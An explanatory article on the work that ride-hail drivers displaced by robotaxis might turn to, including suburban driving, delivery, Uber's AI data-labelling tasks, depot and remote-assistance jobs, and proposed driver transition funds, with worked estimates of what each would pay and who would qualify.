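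Drivers would have a lot of work to replace. A robotaxi that makes 25 trips a day does work that would take human drivers about 117 hours a week, or four part-time drivers by Uber's estimate.

### Driving where robotaxis don't go

The easiest move is to keep driving for Uber somewhere else. It takes no new car, account or training, and the driver remains an independent contractor. The options include the 8,000 American cities where Uber doesn't expect robotaxis to work any time soon. In August 2026 Uber told investors that its suburban and sparser markets were growing about 1.5 times as fast as its dense ones. Prashanth Mahendra-Rajah, then the chief financial officer, estimated on Uber's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) that the company had captured only about 20% of the opportunity in such places.

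Neither figure shows how many more drivers the suburbs need or what they would earn there. Uber says its margins are higher in these markets, but that does not help drivers. Mahendra-Rajah also said the cheaper Wait & Save fare suits the suburbs especially well because cars there are further apart. That distance can mean a longer unpaid trip to each pick-up for the driver.

Getting to the suburb costs money too. Suppose a city driver earns the national average of $24.41 an hour, or $195 in an eight-hour day, and switches to a suburb 25 miles away. If the round trip takes an hour and costs $15 in fuel and wear, the driver would make about $156 in the same eight hours at the same hourly rate. Switching pays only if robotaxis have cut the driver's earnings in the city by more than a fifth. Drivers who already live in the suburb avoid the commute, but they would have to compete with the newcomers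 for trips.

Robotaxis will soon reach some suburbs. Uber and Lucid are already testing driverless cars in Palo Alto and other towns well south of San Francisco.

### Delivering food

The Rideshare Guy reported a survey in which a third of drivers were concerned about the spread of robotaxis, and many were considering delivery or working for several apps at once. American couriers are usually independent contractors, as drivers are, and most drivers could start delivering with the car they have.

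Uber's delivery bookings rose 25% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, but courier work probably grew more slowly. Bookings include the price of the goods, none of which goes to the courier. If a customer orders $60 of groceries instead of a $30 meal, bookings double but the courier still makes only one delivery. Uber's grocery and retail bookings were growing by roughly 40% a year, faster than restaurant orders.

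If many drivers switched to delivery, there would also be less work for each courier. If 3,000 drivers joined 10,000 couriers in a city and orders stayed the same, the average courier would get 23% fewer deliveries. Orders would have to grow by 30% to prevent that drop.

Delivery is also being automated. Uber's (2026) April safety guidelines cover autonomous delivery as well as autonomous rides. Uber could use its robotaxis to carry meals when few people want a ride, which is when drivers without passengers would most want to deliver food.

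### Small jobs on a phone

In October 2025 Uber announced a US pilot of "digital tasks" that drivers do on their phones. Drivers could record speech in certain languages or accents, enter documents in different languages, or submit photos, according to Fortune (2025). The work comes from Uber AI Solutions, a division that sells data to companies training AI models.

Uber published no pay rates for the AI training work. Axios' *Uber wants drivers to train AI in their free time* (2025) described screenshots from the launch showing one task that paid 50 cents and took two to three minutes, and another that paid $1 and took one to three minutes. A driver working without a break would earn $10 to $15 an hour on the first and $20 to $60 on the second. Uber said the screenshots did not represent real tasks.

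Drivers' earnings from these tasks depend on how many are available as well as how much each pays. At 50 cents to $1 each, a driver would need 100 to 200 tasks a week to replace $100 of lost weekly income. Uber did not promise that many and said availability would depend on "client needs". According to PYMNTS's *Uber Lets US Drivers Earn Extra Income With AI Data Labeling Tasks*, Uber was also considering opening the tasks to people who don't drive. Drivers would then have to compete with them for the work.

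Khosrowshahi presented the tasks as a way to earn during downtime, but Capital Brief cited a report that Uber wouldn't let drivers do them while waiting for a ride. If so, drivers would have to stop looking for passengers to do a task that pays a dollar.

Khosrowshahi told investors in November 2025 that some of the work at Uber AI Solutions paid more and required a PhD, for example in physics. Other jobs include annotating video and judging the answers of AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes the division's workers as independent contractors, so switching to this work would not help a driver get sick pay or unemployment benefits.

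The sociologist Antonio Casilli doubts that such work will make drivers better off. His *AI, Uber, and the Great Digital Labor Convergence* cites his group's research in rich and poor countries, which found that labelling data can pay as little as $6 a month. That is the bottom of a worldwide range and doesn't show what an American driver would earn. Uber's product chief, Sachin Kansal, said in an interview reported by the Inquirer that Uber intended the tasks to keep attracting drivers to the app, not as an answer to displacement by autonomous vehicles.

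### Collecting data and watching the road

AV Labs, Uber's data-collection team, offers work closer to what drivers do now, because someone has to drive its hundreds of sensor-equipped cars. In its August remarks, Uber didn't say who drives them, whether those drivers are employees, or what they earn.

Uber says the cars can collect "millions of miles" of data a month, which gives a rough idea of how many jobs there could be. At an average of 20 miles an hour, each million miles takes 50,000 hours of driving, enough for about 290 full-time jobs. Five million miles a month would support about 1,450. By Uber's ratio, the 2,000 driverless cars it expects at the end of 2027 would do the work of 8,000 drivers, most of them part-time.

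A current driver could probably do this job with little training. But the job is unlikely to last long, because developers want the data so that their cars can drive themselves.

Minneapolis has considered creating jobs inside robotaxis. Rogelberg (2026), in *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*, reports on a proposed ordinance that would require a human "safety monitor" in each car, paid at least a minimum wage. If a robotaxi ran 18 hours a day, its monitors would work 126 hours a week, slightly more than the 117 hours of driving it replaced, and they wouldn't have to supply a car. But the robotaxi company would be paying for as much labour as before, on top of an expensive vehicle, and might stay out of Minneapolis.

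### How many jobs a depot creates

Most of the people who charge and clean robotaxis will not work for Uber. Uber has chosen the car-rental company Hertz to run its Lucid fleet, according to The Rideshare Guy. But Uber said in February 2026 that its field support teams were already handling towing, cleaning and lost items in several markets.

People who work regular depot shifts for a company like Hertz would normally be employees, with a minimum wage and overtime pay. Washington's revised bill included bargaining rights for repair contractors, which suggests that some of the work may still go to contractors.

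A hypothetical depot serves 200 robotaxis, each making 25 trips a day. Human drivers would need 23,400 hours a week for those trips, the equivalent of 585 full-time jobs, or 800 drivers by Uber's ratio. The depot would need 35 full-time workers if each car needs an hour of cleaning, charging and inspection a day, or 105 if each car needs three hours.

The robotaxis also need remote staff to help when they get stuck. If each worker could look after 20 cars at a time, covering the fleet day and night would take another 42 full-time workers. That would bring the total to 77 to 147 jobs, or about 13% to 25% of the driving work that the cars replaced.

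A real depot could need more or fewer people, but not nearly enough to replace all the lost work. That would take nearly 17 hours of labour per car every day, and a robotaxi that needed that much would save its owner almost nothing on labour. According to Axios, Waymo argues that robotaxis will create an ecosystem of supporting jobs. They will create some, but far fewer than the driving jobs they replace unless the number of rides grows enormously.

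Even those jobs may not suit the drivers who lose work. Depots are busiest when few people want rides, often at night, and they need staff on fixed shifts. Uber says many of its drivers, including caregivers, rely on work they can fit around other duties. Remote assistance could in principle be done from home, but it could also be done from another state or country. According to Rogers, Washington's revised bill would have let the city limit remote operators' hours, set how many cars each could handle and require them to hold a driver's licence. Former Uber drivers could easily have met the licence requirement.

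### Who would pay for a transition fund?

A transition fund would collect money from robotaxi companies or their riders and spend it on drivers who lose work. Uber has not said it would pay into one. Axios reports that the company supports a "transition strategy" for displaced workers, a much vaguer commitment. In its policy paper, Uber called for policies that support "alternative pathways" and admitted that "we don't have all the answers", but it proposed no fund or amount of money. Uber's description of the $10 billion robotaxi plan lists nothing for drivers.

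Others have made more definite proposals.

| Proposal | Who would pay | Who would benefit | What it would provide | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta drivers' union | Robotaxi companies or riders, through a fee of 50 cents to $1 a ride | Displaced workers | Job training, grants and other programmes | The union asked the city council for it |
| Washington, DC, bill | Robotaxi companies, through permit fees, a mileage tax and fines | Displaced taxi and ride-share drivers | Vocational training and other workforce programmes | A committee rejected the bill in November 2026 |
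| Waymo | Waymo | Displaced drivers | $20 million of support | Waymo offered to create it |

Washington's plan was the most detailed. According to BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, the bill would have given half of the fund's remaining money to public transport and half to programmes for displaced ride-share drivers. Velazquez (2026) reports that two city departments would also have had to study the effect on workers and recommend ways to help them.

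The drivers' half would have been modest. If a company ran 200 cars that each covered 250 miles a day, the 15-cent mileage tax would raise about $2.7 million a year. Its $6 million permit would add $2 million a year. Before any administrative costs, the drivers' half would be about $2.4 million a year, or nearly $3,000 for each of the 800 drivers whose work the cars would do. A driver who works 29 hours a week at the national average rate takes in that much in a little over four weeks.

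That could pay for a short course, such as one for a commercial driving licence, but not for living costs during a long one.

Waymo's $20 million offer would also be small if it had to cover the whole country. By Uber's ratio, the roughly 4,000 cars Waymo had in mid-2026 do the work of 16,000 drivers, so the money would come to a single payment of $1,250 each. Axios does not report the fund's location, rules or timetable. A $1 fee on each of Waymo's 500,000 weekly rides would raise $20 million every 40 weeks.

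### Who counts as displaced?

Any fund has to decide who can claim, and a factory's redundancy list has no equivalent on Uber. Suppose robotaxis arrive in a city with three drivers:

- Ana drives 40 hours a week. She loses a fifth of her trips, or about $195 a week, but carries on.
- Ben has an office job and drove five hours a week, earning about $122. He quits.
- Carla gets fewer trips from Uber, so she spends more time on Lyft and earns as much as before.

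If a fund paid only people who had stopped driving, Ben would qualify but Ana would not, even though she lost more. A fund based only on Uber's records would pay Carla, who lost nothing. To treat all three fairly, a fund would need to know their earnings from every app, using data from the companies or tax returns.

Total earnings would still not show the cause of a drop. Ana might have lost trips because more people signed up to drive, or because she took a month off. Working for several apps can also reduce a driver's trips. One worker told Velazquez that the apps place people who drive consistently in higher tiers and give them priority for rides. If Carla dropped a tier on Uber after moving to Lyft, it would be hard to tell how much of her lost Uber work was due to robotaxis.

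A minimum number of hours would keep out people who barely depended on driving. But if the fund required 20 hours a week on Uber, it would exclude 61% of the company's drivers and couriers worldwide, including some who work full-time across several apps.

The amount each person gets also depends on how many people are eligible. Washington's $2.4 million a year would be nearly $3,000 each for 800 drivers, but only about $68 each if all of the city's roughly 35,000 gig workers could claim. The Institute for Progress urged the council to simplify its help for displaced drivers. One simple method would be to pay everyone who had completed a minimum number of trips in the year before robotaxis arrived, in proportion to those trips. Drivers wouldn't have to prove why their income fell, though some of the money would go to drivers who had lost no income.

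Even that method would miss the people Uber would have recruited without the robotaxis. They have no trips to count, and most will never know they missed out on the work.
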